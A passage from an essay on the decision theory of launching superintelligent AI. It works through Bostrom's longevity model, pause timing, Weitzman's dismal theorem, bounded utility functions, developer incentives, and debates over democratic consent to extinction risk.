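The 45% figure depends on the assumption that people face the same risk of death every year. If everyone were certain to live exactly 40 more years, those years would be worth 23.3 undiscounted years at a 3% discount rate, and endless life would justify a risk of only 30%. The ceiling also disappears for anyone who rejects pure time preference. At 3%, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today, and many people would struggle to justify that difference if they will be just as alive then.

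### When waiting makes the launch safer

In most of Bostrom's versions, people can also wait while safety research lowers the risk, though some of them die before the launch. If research lowers the risk at a continuous rate *r*, his formulas imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(go/no-go cut-off) × (*m*<sub>0</sub> + ρ)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + ρ + *r*),

where *m*<sub>0</sub> is the present death rate, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5% a year. If the risk is already below this level, they should launch immediately. The table applies the formula without discounting.

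| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 5% | 32% | none | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Each yearly fall is a percentage of the current risk, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 50% to 45%. An early launch is favoured when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon finished. The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress, or when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. For example, a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year justifies waiting about 31 years.

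The option of waiting limits the acceptable risk even when utility is unbounded. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the prospect of endless life raises the highest risk at which launching beats waiting only from 18.6% to 19.2%. Nobody should launch at a 50% risk, however large the benefit, because waiting offers the same benefit at a lower risk. This limit depends entirely on progress in safety. If safety research stalls, the acceptable risk returns to 97%, the limit when the only choice is to launch now or never.

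Discounting can lower or raise the launch level. At a 3% discount rate, with the risk falling by 10% a year, the level drops from 19% to 15%, because the distant years that success would add count for less. If life after the launch is twice as good, the level rises to 25%, and with unlimited quality it rises to 34%, because impatient people want to reach the better life sooner. Diminishing returns make people more careful. Without them, people who discount at 3% should launch at once when the starting risk is 20% and success doubles the quality of life. With γ at 0.26, they should wait about 13 months.

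One of Bostrom's simplifications makes waiting look more harmful than it is. In his model, 2.5% of people die each year of delay. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year, since most people are far from the end of their lives. With 0.8% in the formula, no discounting and a risk that falls by 10% a year, people should launch immediately only if the risk is below about 6%, instead of 19%. The death rate would rise as the present population aged, so waiting would become more harmful later on.

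### A short pause near the end

Bostrom expects the pace of safety research to vary. He divides the time before launch into two phases, before and after an AI capable of the transition exists. In the first, researchers can study only weaker systems. In the second, they can test the capable system itself and use it to help with the research, so he expects weeks or months of rapid progress, then fast progress for about a year, and then a long slowdown. He sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for months or a few years at the start of the second phase. Some scenarios also favour hurrying through the first phase to reach the rapid progress sooner.

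In another version, nobody knows the starting risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk fails the test 30% of the time. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. Such tests can expose a very risky system, but they rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, so it would be hard to use them to enforce a rule against launching above a 10% risk.

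Bostrom writes that his analysis does not on its own imply a particular policy. Nobody controls the launch date, and an attempt to delay it could backfire. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, push development into military programmes or less careful countries, or become permanent. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, making progress afterwards more sudden and dangerous. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its technical lead to work on safety, because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up.

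### The full cup

The go/no-go cut-off varies widely between people around the average. With a 3% discount rate and no change in the quality of life, it is about 80% for someone with 8 years left to live and about 36% for someone with 55. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as prioritarians do, usually favours an earlier launch too.

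An exception is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, which holds that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living much longer adds little, because a life is like a cup that can hold only so much. If so, longer lives lose most of their value as a reward, and the young have the most to lose from an early launch because the old have already had their full share. Bostrom accepts that this view would justify much longer delays.

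The highest acceptable risk depends on how much the later years are worth. Suppose a 33-year-old will live either 40 more years or 1,400, with no discounting. If each year after seventy counts for a tenth of an earlier one, the limit is 78%. It falls to 27% if later years count for a hundredth, and to zero if they count for nothing. Even then, doubling the quality of the years before seventy would justify a 50% risk.

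Bostrom suspects that the view confuses old age with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that now come with it. A life of restored health, among friends who also expect to live for centuries, might be worth continuing. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The relatives and others who made decisions for them underestimated how much the patients valued the time. A year later, the surviving patients were even less willing to give up time.

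This is good evidence that years after seventy still add value to a life. It is much weaker evidence on whether someone's seven-hundredth year would be worth as much as their seventieth, since nobody has lived long enough to judge. But a low limit on acceptable risk requires the later years to be almost worthless, which is a much stronger claim than that they are worth somewhat less.

### Later generations

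In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds it strange that Bostrom focuses on existing people, since his earlier work emphasized the enormous number of people who might live in the far future. Häggström calls this restriction "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom present a case for speed and, if challenged, say he was only working out what one perspective implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to publish this analysis first.

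Bostrom has said in online discussion that he wouldn't argue for the person-affecting stance as correct or as his overall view. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can usefully study such parts separately. He also argues that governments act more as if they want to benefit their present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. That seems true, but his critics don't need to assume equal concern, because someone who gives later generations even a little weight may reach a very different answer.

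Suppose that every future generation is as large as the present one and lives for 73 years, and that AI could prevent these people from existing but would not improve their lives. Counting ten such generations lowers the undiscounted go/no-go cut-off from 97% to 64%. Counting a hundred lowers it to 16%, and counting a thousand lowers it to 1.8%. But if successful AI made the lives of those thousand generations 10% more valuable, the cut-off would be about 11%, and if it doubled their value, about 50%. So the objection is strongest against people who want AI mainly for their own longevity.

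Concern for later generations also affects how long to wait. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. Launching after 8.8 years, when the risk is 32%, maximizes existing people's life expectancy at about 774 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait another 13 years and halve the risk to 16%.

### What existing people want

Many people alive today care about what happens after they die. Critics online point out that people want their children to have good lives and humanity to continue. A politician who learned that everyone would become infertile, but otherwise live happily, would surely regard this as a catastrophe, even though it would not lower the total in a model that adds up the years lived by people now alive.

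Bostrom considers concern for other people, but only for those already alive. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and the young may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, so he thinks the two roughly cancel out. He has agreed that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis, which he has not done. Others doubt that this wish is very strong, citing falling birth rates and surveys in which people asked in the simplest way don't consider extinction uniquely bad. Falling birth rates are not clear evidence of a weak wish, though, because people who have few children can still care whether anyone has them.

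Häggström thinks that ordinary people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a thousand-year life, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Someone could reply that they misunderstand their own interests, but he doesn't think that would justify overriding their wishes. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström gives no survey data for his guess, but it fits Bostrom's own remark about the coin toss, and both are reasons to think that a γ of 0.26 understates how cautious people are about their lives.

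Another critic started from a footnote in which Bostrom says that *p* could more generally stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch. As in Jones's model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then exactly as bad as killing 97% of people for certain. In Bostrom's case, the killing would be done so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, yet it at least leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that the lottery leaves people with very unequal lives. Those are fair reasons to think the lottery is worse than risking everyone's death, but they don't make that risk attractive.

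### Ways to live longer without superintelligence

The comparison of 40 years with 1,400 also assumes that medicine won't achieve much by itself. If ordinary research, perhaps with help from weaker AI, raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 200, the go/no-go cut-off at a 3% discount rate would fall from 44% to 12%. Bostrom grants that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify a much later launch, and calculates the best pause if death rates fell to one in 1,400 beforehand. Critics complain that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. He has replied that progress against ageing has been slow, and he thinks AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be another reason to pause late instead of early.

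Critics also predicted that people would quote the paper as a simple argument for speed, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. One of the paper's most quotable lines, "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", is a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) uses almost the same words to argue against a pause. It argues mainly that progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably end in a long AI winter.

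Suppose that in Bostrom's model the risk from launching AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Launching now gives a life expectancy of 700 years, and waiting 9.4 years gives about 910. If a pause might instead become permanent and leave everyone with their present life expectancy of 40 years, pausing is still better than launching now as long as the chance of a permanent pause is below about 24%.

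## When the possible loss is also unlimited

In Bostrom's longevity model, if the risk falls by 10% a year, launching at a 50% risk is a mistake however large the reward, because people who wait can have the same reward at a lower risk. Unbounded utility does not by itself favour taking the gamble outside that model either, because someone with unbounded utility sees no limit to what AI could bring or to what humanity could lose by launching it too soon.

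### Launching now or waiting

Let *V* be the utility of success, with catastrophe at 0. Launching now leads to catastrophe with probability *p*<sub>1</sub>, so it is worth (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*V*. Waiting lowers the risk to *p*<sub>2</sub> but costs a share *d* of the prize, since some of the benefits come too late. Waiting is therefore worth (1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)(1 − *d*)*V*. *V* appears on both sides and cancels, so launching now is better only when

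*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub> < (1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) × *d*.

If the later risk is small, the right-hand side is roughly *d*. An extra 5% risk, for example, is worth taking only if delay would lose about 5% or more of the value of success. This holds whether success is twice as good as the present or a trillion times as good. Diminishing returns slightly strengthen the case for waiting, because losing 5% of the value of a wonderful future reduces its utility by less than 5%.

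All this assumes that the prize will still be available later. If declining now means losing it for good, the alternative to launching is the status quo, with a utility of 1, and the break-even risk is again 1 − 1/*V*. In intermediate cases, a delay carries some chance of losing the prize, perhaps because a temporary ban becomes permanent. In the table, waiting lowers the risk to 5% and reduces the prize by 1%. The last column adds a one-in-five chance that waiting leaves humanity with the status quo forever.

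| Utility of success (*V*) | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Now or later | Now or later, with a 20% chance of losing the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 6% | 15% |
| 10 | 90% | 6% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 6% | 25% |
| 10<sup>30</sup> | just under 100% | 6% | 25% |

When waiting is possible, the acceptable risk levels off as the prize grows. Even an enormous prize justifies a 99% risk today only if waiting carries about a 99% chance of losing the prize. So for a fanatic deciding when to launch, the chance that the opportunity will disappear matters far more than how good success would be.

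### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, makes this comparison for an exceptionally large prize, the settlement of our local supercluster of galaxies. He estimates that it has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars and cautiously assumes that ten billion people could live around each. Every second of delay then loses more than ten trillion potential lives, or about 10<sup>29</sup> if computers can run human minds. A utilitarian might conclude that settling the supercluster quickly matters more than almost anything else.

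Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. He calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years, which is 1% of a billion years. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about one in a billion.

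The essay also considers the view that only the interests of people already alive count. If none of them could live long enough to benefit from settling the galaxies, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, a loss Bostrom compares in scale to poverty and disease. But he thinks there is at least a 1% chance that the necessary breakthroughs will come in time for some of them. They would have to survive until then, so on this view speed matters as well as safety. Bostrom (2026) also counts only the interests of existing people, which is why the pauses it recommends are so short.

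The two papers may seem to contradict each other, but most of the difference is in *d*.

| What counts | Share of the prize lost in a year's delay | Delay worth accepting to cut the risk by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| All future lives equally, over a billion years | one-billionth | 10 million years |
| Long lives for people now alive, 0.8% of whom die each year | 0.8% | about 15 months |
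| All future benefits, discounted at 3% a year | 3% | about 4 months |

People who care about the largest possible benefit therefore have the strongest reason to wait. Similarly, in Jones's growth model, giving the future more weight lowered the risk worth taking for a singularity when AI left death rates unchanged.

### Dangers that build up during a delay

The ten-million-year figure counts the value lost by arriving late but not the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. If that chance is 0.1% a year, waiting ten years loses about 1% of the future's expected value, so a one-point cut in AI risk is worth a delay of about ten years rather than ten million.

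Background dangers also determine the best time to launch. Suppose the only aim is to reach the good future. Each year, other causes end humanity with a small probability μ (mu), and a launch at time *t* succeeds with probability *a*(*t*). The chance of reaching the good future is the chance of surviving until *t* multiplied by *a*(*t*). Waiting a little longer raises the second factor at the proportional rate *a*′(*t*)/*a*(*t*) and lowers the first at the rate μ. Humanity should therefore wait as long as the chance of a successful launch is growing faster than μ, and launch once it isn't. If the AI risk falls at a continuous rate *r*, the best time to launch is when it reaches

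μ/(μ + *r*).

If the background danger is 0.1% a year and the AI risk falls by 10% a year, humanity should launch once the AI risk reaches about 1%. If safety research slows so that the AI risk falls by only 1% a year, that threshold rises to about 9%. If research stops making progress, humanity should launch at once, even at a 95% risk, because waiting adds background danger without lowering the AI risk.

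That last result depends on treating the good future as so valuable that nothing before it matters. Someone who also values the present world might prefer to keep it for as long as it lasts, which is 1,000 years on average if the chance of it ending is 0.1% a year. Once safety has stopped improving, the choice is effectively between launching and never launching, and the value of the good future matters again.

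A government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it sees a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war, and the AI risk is falling by 10% a year, then by the same formula it should launch when the risk reaches about 9%, while humanity as a whole should wait until it reaches 1%. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 20% to 5% could then prompt an immediate launch. But the government would eventually have launched at 9% anyway, so the technique does harm only if an agreement or some other obstacle would have prevented that later launch.

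Some background dangers last until a new technology removes them. If nuclear weapons pose the same danger every year until better defences exist, developing those defences in half the time halves the total exposure. This favours launching AI sooner only to the extent that AI would provide those defences without creating comparable dangers of its own.

### The dismal theorem

In these comparisons, catastrophe has a utility of 0, the lowest possible value. But many standard utility functions have no lower bound. When γ = 2, the CRRA utility of consumption *c* is −1/*c*, which falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The economist Martin Weitzman showed how serious a problem this can be in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

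Weitzman asks how much consumption society should give up today to guarantee one extra unit in about two centuries. The poorer people are by then, the more that unit will matter to them. With γ at 2, it is worth 1/*c*<sup>2</sup>, where *c* is future consumption relative to today's. If climate change cuts consumption to a tenth of today's level, the extra unit is worth 100 times as much as a unit today.

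The answer then depends on how quickly probability falls as losses grow. Let *x* measure the loss, so that consumption falls to *e*<sup>−*x*</sup> of its present level and the extra unit is worth *e*<sup>2*x*</sup>. If *x* follows a bell curve of known width, its probabilities fall fast enough to keep the average of *e*<sup>2*x*</sup> finite. But people have to estimate the width from limited evidence. Averaging over all the widths that the evidence allows gives a distribution with "fat tails", in which the probability of a loss *x* falls only like a power of *x*, such as 1/*x*<sup>10</sup>. Since *e*<sup>2*x*</sup> eventually outgrows any power of *x*, the average is infinite. More evidence raises the power, but no finite amount makes the average finite. This is the core of what Weitzman calls the dismal theorem.

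Taken literally, the result means that society should give up nearly everything it has for a little more security. Weitzman doesn't recommend that. He adds a minimum level of consumption, below which civilization ends, and sets it according to how much society would pay to avoid a small risk of that happening. The minimum is about 1% of present consumption if avoiding a 1% risk is worth one year's consumption, and about 0.1% if it is worth ten years' consumption.

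The price is now finite, but it depends heavily on which figure is right. With the first minimum, a one-in-a-million chance of falling that low adds about one cent to what society should pay today for a guaranteed future dollar, before any discounting. With the second, the same chance adds about one dollar. Weitzman argues that people can easily remove the infinity, but the resulting number depends on limits they don't understand.

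### The replies to Weitzman

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), the Yale economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. A later version, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), explains that the theorem requires both sufficiently fat tails and a utility function that falls without limit. Suppose the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to *c*<sup>*k*</sup>, where a smaller *k* means a fatter tail. Expected utility is then finite whenever γ is less than *k* + 2. If *k* is 1.5, for example, expected utility is finite when γ is 2.5 but not when γ is 4.

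Nordhaus also finds it implausible that utility has no lower bound. He imagines an asteroid that might reduce consumption to zero and that society could deflect for $10 trillion. If γ is above 1, society should pay even if the chance of impact were one in 10<sup>1,000,000</sup>. He adds that the distribution of past collapses in consumption doesn't seem to have fat enough tails for the theorem to apply. But this is weak evidence about extinction, because historical records come only from disasters that left survivors.

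Nordhaus also objects that the theorem doesn't compare policies. If no policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, they don't affect which policy is best. Likewise, a terrible possibility that is equally likely with and without AI is no reason to launch it or to refuse it.

Weitzman replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that Nordhaus uses CRRA utility, with γ set to 2, in all his own climate models. If that function gives absurd results for extreme losses, then the models' reassuring results also depend on an assumption about the function's shape. They depend on the shape of the damage curve too, because many curves fit the assumed damage at low temperatures about equally well but give enormously different figures at high ones. Jones's figures for infinite consumption similarly depend on the assumed shape of the utility function at very high consumption.

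In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) sorts the criticisms into three groups and finds only one convincing. Some economists had pointed out that an infinite price for the first unit of security doesn't imply an infinite total. Once society has set aside a guaranteed reserve, future consumption can't fall to zero, and the next unit has a finite price. Millner replies that no climate policy can guarantee such a reserve. Others had argued that physical limits on warming rule out fat tails. Millner accepts that such limits may exist, but notes that any chance of zero consumption makes expected utility infinitely negative when γ is 1 or more.

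Millner accepts the criticism that CRRA utility is the wrong function for catastrophes. Replacing it isn't simple, because society's utility can be unbounded even if every individual's utility has a floor. Suppose that half of the people have a floor of −4, a quarter have a floor of −16, an eighth have a floor of −64, and so on. In the worst case, these groups add −2, −4, −8 and so on to average utility, which falls without limit. A real population is finite, so its average would be finite too, but a few exceptionally fearful people would largely determine it.

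If extinction counts as zero consumption, CRRA utility with γ at 1 or more gives it a utility of minus infinity. Launching AI risks extinction, but declining it also leaves some chance of extinction, from nuclear war for example. Both options therefore have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the theory can't rank them and doesn't forbid launching AI. Jones avoids this problem by giving death a finite utility.

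### A floor as well as a ceiling

In *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* (2014), Arrow and Priebsch argue that gambles with infinite expected utility are inconsistent with the axioms of expected utility theory. Like the St Petersburg game, such gambles violate continuity, whether they are infinitely good or infinitely bad. Economists must therefore either exclude fat-tailed gambles or bound the utility function. Arrow and Priebsch explore the second option and propose functions with both a ceiling and a floor.

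No CRRA function is bounded both above and below. A function with both bounds has to behave like a CRRA function with γ below 1 when consumption is low and γ above 1 when it is high, so people's aversion to proportional risks has to increase as they get richer. The formula from the double-or-nothing game, *Mx*/(*x* + *M* − 1), meets this condition because its equivalent of γ rises from 0 towards 2 as *x* grows.

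As Millner notes, Arrow showed in 1974 that if utility has a floor and diminishing returns, expected utility is finite for every gamble with a finite average payoff. Someone who thinks the average benefit of AI is finite could therefore keep expected utility finite without also putting a ceiling on utility.

A floor on utility has its own problems. One is what Beckstead and Thomas call negative timidity, which means passing up a deal that would greatly reduce possible suffering because it slightly raises the chance of it. If a thousand years of misery already brings someone very close to their floor, they would choose a 50% risk of a billion years of misery over a 50.1% risk of a thousand years. This choice is at least as hard to defend as refusing a tiny extra risk for an enormous gain, and probably harder.

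### Futures worse than extinction

Extinction ends suffering as well as happiness, so it may not be the worst possible outcome. A badly designed AI, or a cruel regime that controlled one, might keep vast numbers of people or other sentient beings in misery for a very long time. Let the utility of such a future be −*S*, and let *s* be its probability if the AI is launched. If the probability of extinction is still *p* and the status quo is safe, launching is worthwhile when (1 − *p* − *s*)*B* − *sS* > 1, or

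*s* < ((1 − *p*)*B* − 1)/(*B* + *S*).

Suppose the status quo has a utility of 1, success has a utility of 100, the terrible future has a utility of −*S*, and there is no risk of extinction. If *S* is 100, the AI is worth launching as long as the chance of the terrible future is below about 50%. That limit falls to about 1% if *S* is 10,000, and to about one in 10,000 if *S* is a million. If utility has no lower bound, a large enough *S* can bring the limit below any given probability above zero.

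This is negative fanaticism, the fanaticism about losses in Russell's example. Beckstead and Thomas call it negative recklessness. For a negative fanatic, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of vast suffering could rule out an AI that would otherwise cure every disease with no risk of extinction.

If utility has no upper or lower bound, a larger possible benefit can make up for a larger possible loss. The highest acceptable chance of the loss then depends mainly on the ratio between the two, which we can't work out just from knowing that both could be unlimited. If the worst future is ten times as bad as the best one is good, and both are enormous, the highest acceptable chance of the worst future is about 9%, again assuming no risk of extinction.

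Negative fanaticism isn't a reliable reason for caution about AI, because the world without AI could also end in vast suffering. A negative fanatic who thinks launching AI would reduce the chance of a sufficiently terrible future should launch it, even at a very high risk of extinction. They should even prefer certain extinction to a wonderful future that carries any chance of something terrible enough.

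The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that ordinary risk aversion can lead people to prefer extinction even if they aren't fanatics. His argument uses Buchak's theory, which gives extra weight to worse outcomes. Suppose that humanity, if it survives, has a 60% chance of a wonderful future with a utility of 1 and a 40% chance of a terrible one with a utility of −1. Survival has an expected utility of 0.2, compared with 0 for extinction. A risk-averse person might instead square the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. They would start from −1 and add 0.6<sup>2</sup> times the gap of 2 between the two futures. Survival is then worth −0.28, which is worse than extinction.

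If the terrible future is as bad as the wonderful one is good, this person prefers survival only if the chance of the wonderful one is above 71%. If the terrible future is ten times as bad as the wonderful one is good, the chance has to be above 95%. Both figures stay the same if the wonderful future is made a trillion times better and the terrible one a trillion times worse.

The argument needs a fairly gloomy view of the future, or of how bad things could get. It also doesn't mean that every small increase in the risk of extinction is an improvement. In the example with a 60% chance of a wonderful future, if the risk of extinction is 10%, lowering it slightly makes the gamble better by this person's standards, even though certain extinction would be better still. If the risk is 50%, lowering it slightly makes the gamble worse. A cautious person's verdict on AI can therefore depend on how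 likely they think extinction is anyway.

### Gambles with no expected utility

When utility has neither a ceiling nor a floor, some gambles have no expected utility at all. Suppose that the quality of the future depends on how many times a coin lands before it comes up heads. If heads first comes up on toss *n*, the future has a utility of 2<sup>*n*</sup> if *n* is odd and −2<sup>*n*</sup> if *n* is even. The chance of each result is 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>, so the expected utility is

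1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …

This sum never settles on a value. Counting two good results for every bad one gives 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 and so on, which grows without limit, while counting two bad results for every good one makes the total fall without limit. All three sums include every possible future exactly once, and nothing about the gamble is a reason to prefer one order to another.

| Utility function | Possible expected utility of a gamble with infinitely many outcomes |
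|---|---|
| Ceiling and floor | always finite |
| Floor but no ceiling | finite or plus infinity |
| Ceiling but no floor | finite or minus infinity |
| Neither | finite, plus or minus infinity, or undefined |

A simple AI gamble with three or four outcomes always has an expected utility. But if launching AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to the coin-toss future, launching has no expected utility either, because a billionth of an undefined number is still undefined. The same is true of not launching if the world without AI has any chance of reaching that future.

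Two such options can sometimes be compared by averaging the difference between them. If launching would make every possible future exactly one unit better, it would clearly be the better choice, even though neither option had an expected utility. But AI would probably change how likely the very best and very worst futures are, so the difference between launching and declining could also be unbounded in both directions. Its average would then be undefined for the same reason, and expected utility could not be used to decide whether to launch, even at a 1% risk of extinction.

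## Whose utility counts, and who consents to the risk

Economic models of whether to accept AI risk usually leave the decision to a benevolent planner who counts everyone's gains and losses. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid even an extinction risk that grows over time but never exceeds a tiny limit, particularly if AI promised fast growth. In reality, companies decide, and each company receives only part of the gain from success and bears only part of the loss from catastrophe.

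### A developer's break-even risk

Suppose the lives and property of everyone in the world are worth a million units, of which 10 are a developer's own assets and the lives of its owners and staff. Success with AI would add 100,000 units, and the developer would keep 100 of them. Catastrophe would destroy everything, but the developer would lose only its own 10 units.

| | Units now | Units after success | Break-even risk, no ceiling | Break-even risk, ceiling at twice present utility |
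|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| Developer | 10 | 110 | 91% | 45% |

The last column uses the curve from the double-or-nothing game. The ceiling halves both figures, so the developer still accepts ten times as much risk as society should. At a 20% risk, launching would raise the developer's expected utility by 47% and lower society's by 16%. The developer would be as cautious as society only if it had already reached 95% of its own ceiling.

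The gap arises because the developer gets a thousandth of the gain but bears only a hundred-thousandth of the loss. The threat of lawsuits can't close it, since extinction would leave nobody to bring them. A charge before launch could close it, but if utility has no ceiling, the charge would have to be 90 units, nine times everything the developer has, to make the developer stop at society's limit of 9.1%.

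A little concern for other people would lower the developer's break-even risk much more. If the developer gave everyone else's gains and losses a thousandth of the weight of its own, its break-even risk without a ceiling would fall from 91% to 17%. At a hundredth, it would be about 10%, close to society's. Wealth should also make owners cautious, as in Jones's model, unless they want something besides money. Häggström suspects that glory and ambition motivate Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, more than money does.

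Competition can remove the limit on how much risk a developer should accept. If a rival will launch an equally dangerous AI anyway, the developer faces the same risk whatever it does, but launching first gives it a chance of winning the prize. It should then launch at any risk short of certain catastrophe, however low the bound on its utility.

### One decision for people with different limits

Even without companies, people would disagree about how much risk to take, since those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose. If three equally large groups expect to live another 8, 40 and 55 years and care only about their own lifespans, their break-even risks are 80%, 44% and 36%. This assumes a 3% discount rate and that success would raise life expectancy to Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years. A single launch would expose all three groups to the same risk, so how much risk is acceptable depends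 on how they make the decision together.

| Rule for launching | Highest risk allowed |
|---|---|
| Everyone must agree | 36% |
| A majority must agree | 44% |
| Launch if it raises the total of discounted years | 54% |
| Any one group may launch | 80% |

The third rule requires comparing one person's utility with another's. The 54% figure comes from giving a year of life the same weight whoever lives it. If each person's present prospects count equally instead, so that someone with 8 years left has as much at stake as someone with 55, the figure rises to 64%. Giving extra weight to the worst off, which Bostrom also considers, would usually favour the groups who want to launch sooner. The last rule most closely resembles a world with several independent developers, where the most eager one decides for everyone.

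In many public decisions, the winners can compensate the losers. Here they could promise a larger share of the benefits to people reluctant to accept the risk, but that may not be enough if utility has a ceiling. At a 3% discount rate, the people with 55 years left would accept at most about a 38% risk, even in exchange for endless life. To accept a 40% risk, they would need better lives as well as longer ones.

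Real attitudes don't follow age this neatly. In a US poll described in Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts*, 53% of people aged 70 or over were more concerned about AI's risks than persuaded of its benefits in 2026, as were 60% of those aged 18 to 24 but only 37% of those aged 25 to 34. The question mentioned harms such as loss of privacy, so it is a poor test of how people would respond to an offer of a much longer life at some risk of extinction.

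### Häggström's demand for consent

A rule that everyone must agree forbids every launch if even one person accepts no risk at all, perhaps because they think seventy years of life is enough. Häggström faces this difficulty when he applies informed consent to AI. In his example, a taxi driver asks the passengers before jumping the bridge, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked very few of the eight billion people whose lives a new model might endanger.

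He finds a precedent in the Manhattan Project, which carried out the first nuclear test in July 1945 after its physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and judged ignition very unlikely, though they wrote that further work was "highly desirable".

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before a risky operation. Häggström draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson to explain why this rule is hard to extend to a technology that affects everyone. Giving each person a veto would let a single refusal stop the project, and most technological progress would halt. Without a veto, people can't opt out, and Hansson thinks it would then be wrong to speak of informed consent.

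Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent instead. That would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters were well informed about it, and he says neither condition holds at present. He adds that even a successful AI would probably upend work and transform society, so companies would need the public's agreement even if nobody's life were at risk. He has since asked more specifically for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

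Others share the complaint. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Its members could study the subject far more thoroughly than billions of voters, but they would consent on everyone else's behalf.

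Majority consent is much weaker than a patient's consent. A 60% majority could expose the other 40% to a risk they had rejected, and young children and future generations would have no vote. Voters would also need to know what risk they were accepting, and experts disagree widely about that.

### Driving, flu and the deaths that AI might prevent

One reply is that people risk each other's lives all the time without asking. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that drivers may run someone over and that people may pass on the flu in conversation. So imposing a risk can't be wrong in itself. Decker thinks that anyone who then argues about the size of the risk has already accepted that only consequences matter.

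Häggström accepts the first part, as he has no objection to minute risks. The second part doesn't follow. Someone can consistently hold that people may impose small risks on one another when nearly everyone does so and benefits from it, but need permission to impose large ones. Drivers have a kind of permission, because elected governments set speed limits and require licences. A 10% risk of extinction would mean 800 million expected deaths, and a few companies would be imposing it on everyone else.

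Decker's other reply is that refusing AI also leads to deaths, since everyone now alive will die without it and extinction would only bring those deaths forward. A dying person who would gladly take the risk has not consented to a ban either. This is a good reason to think that refusal needs justification too. But a patient's consent covers only the risk to that patient. It wouldn't entitle a surgeon to use a treatment that might kill everyone else in the hospital, even if the patient would certainly die without it.

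Extinction would also prevent later generations from existing, and Decker concedes that those people would refuse the gamble if asked. But even a slight change in the timing of conceptions would produce different people, so Decker thinks it makes little sense to consult them and more sense to respect the preferences of people now alive. As Bostrom's critics pointed out, however, many people now alive also want humanity to continue.

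A consent requirement restricts risk-taking whether or not utility has a ceiling. Even if AI's possible benefits were unlimited and everyone's expected utility would rise, a company would have to wait until people agreed. But the requirement doesn't set a maximum risk. Voters who saw no limit to the value of success could approve a 99% risk, and a majority of very cautious voters could reject a one-in-a-million risk that a ceiling on total utility would allow. Such a ceiling can also forbid a gamble that every individual would accept, because it conflicts with ex ante Pareto, the principle that an option is better if it gives everyone higher expected utility.

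### What the public would accept

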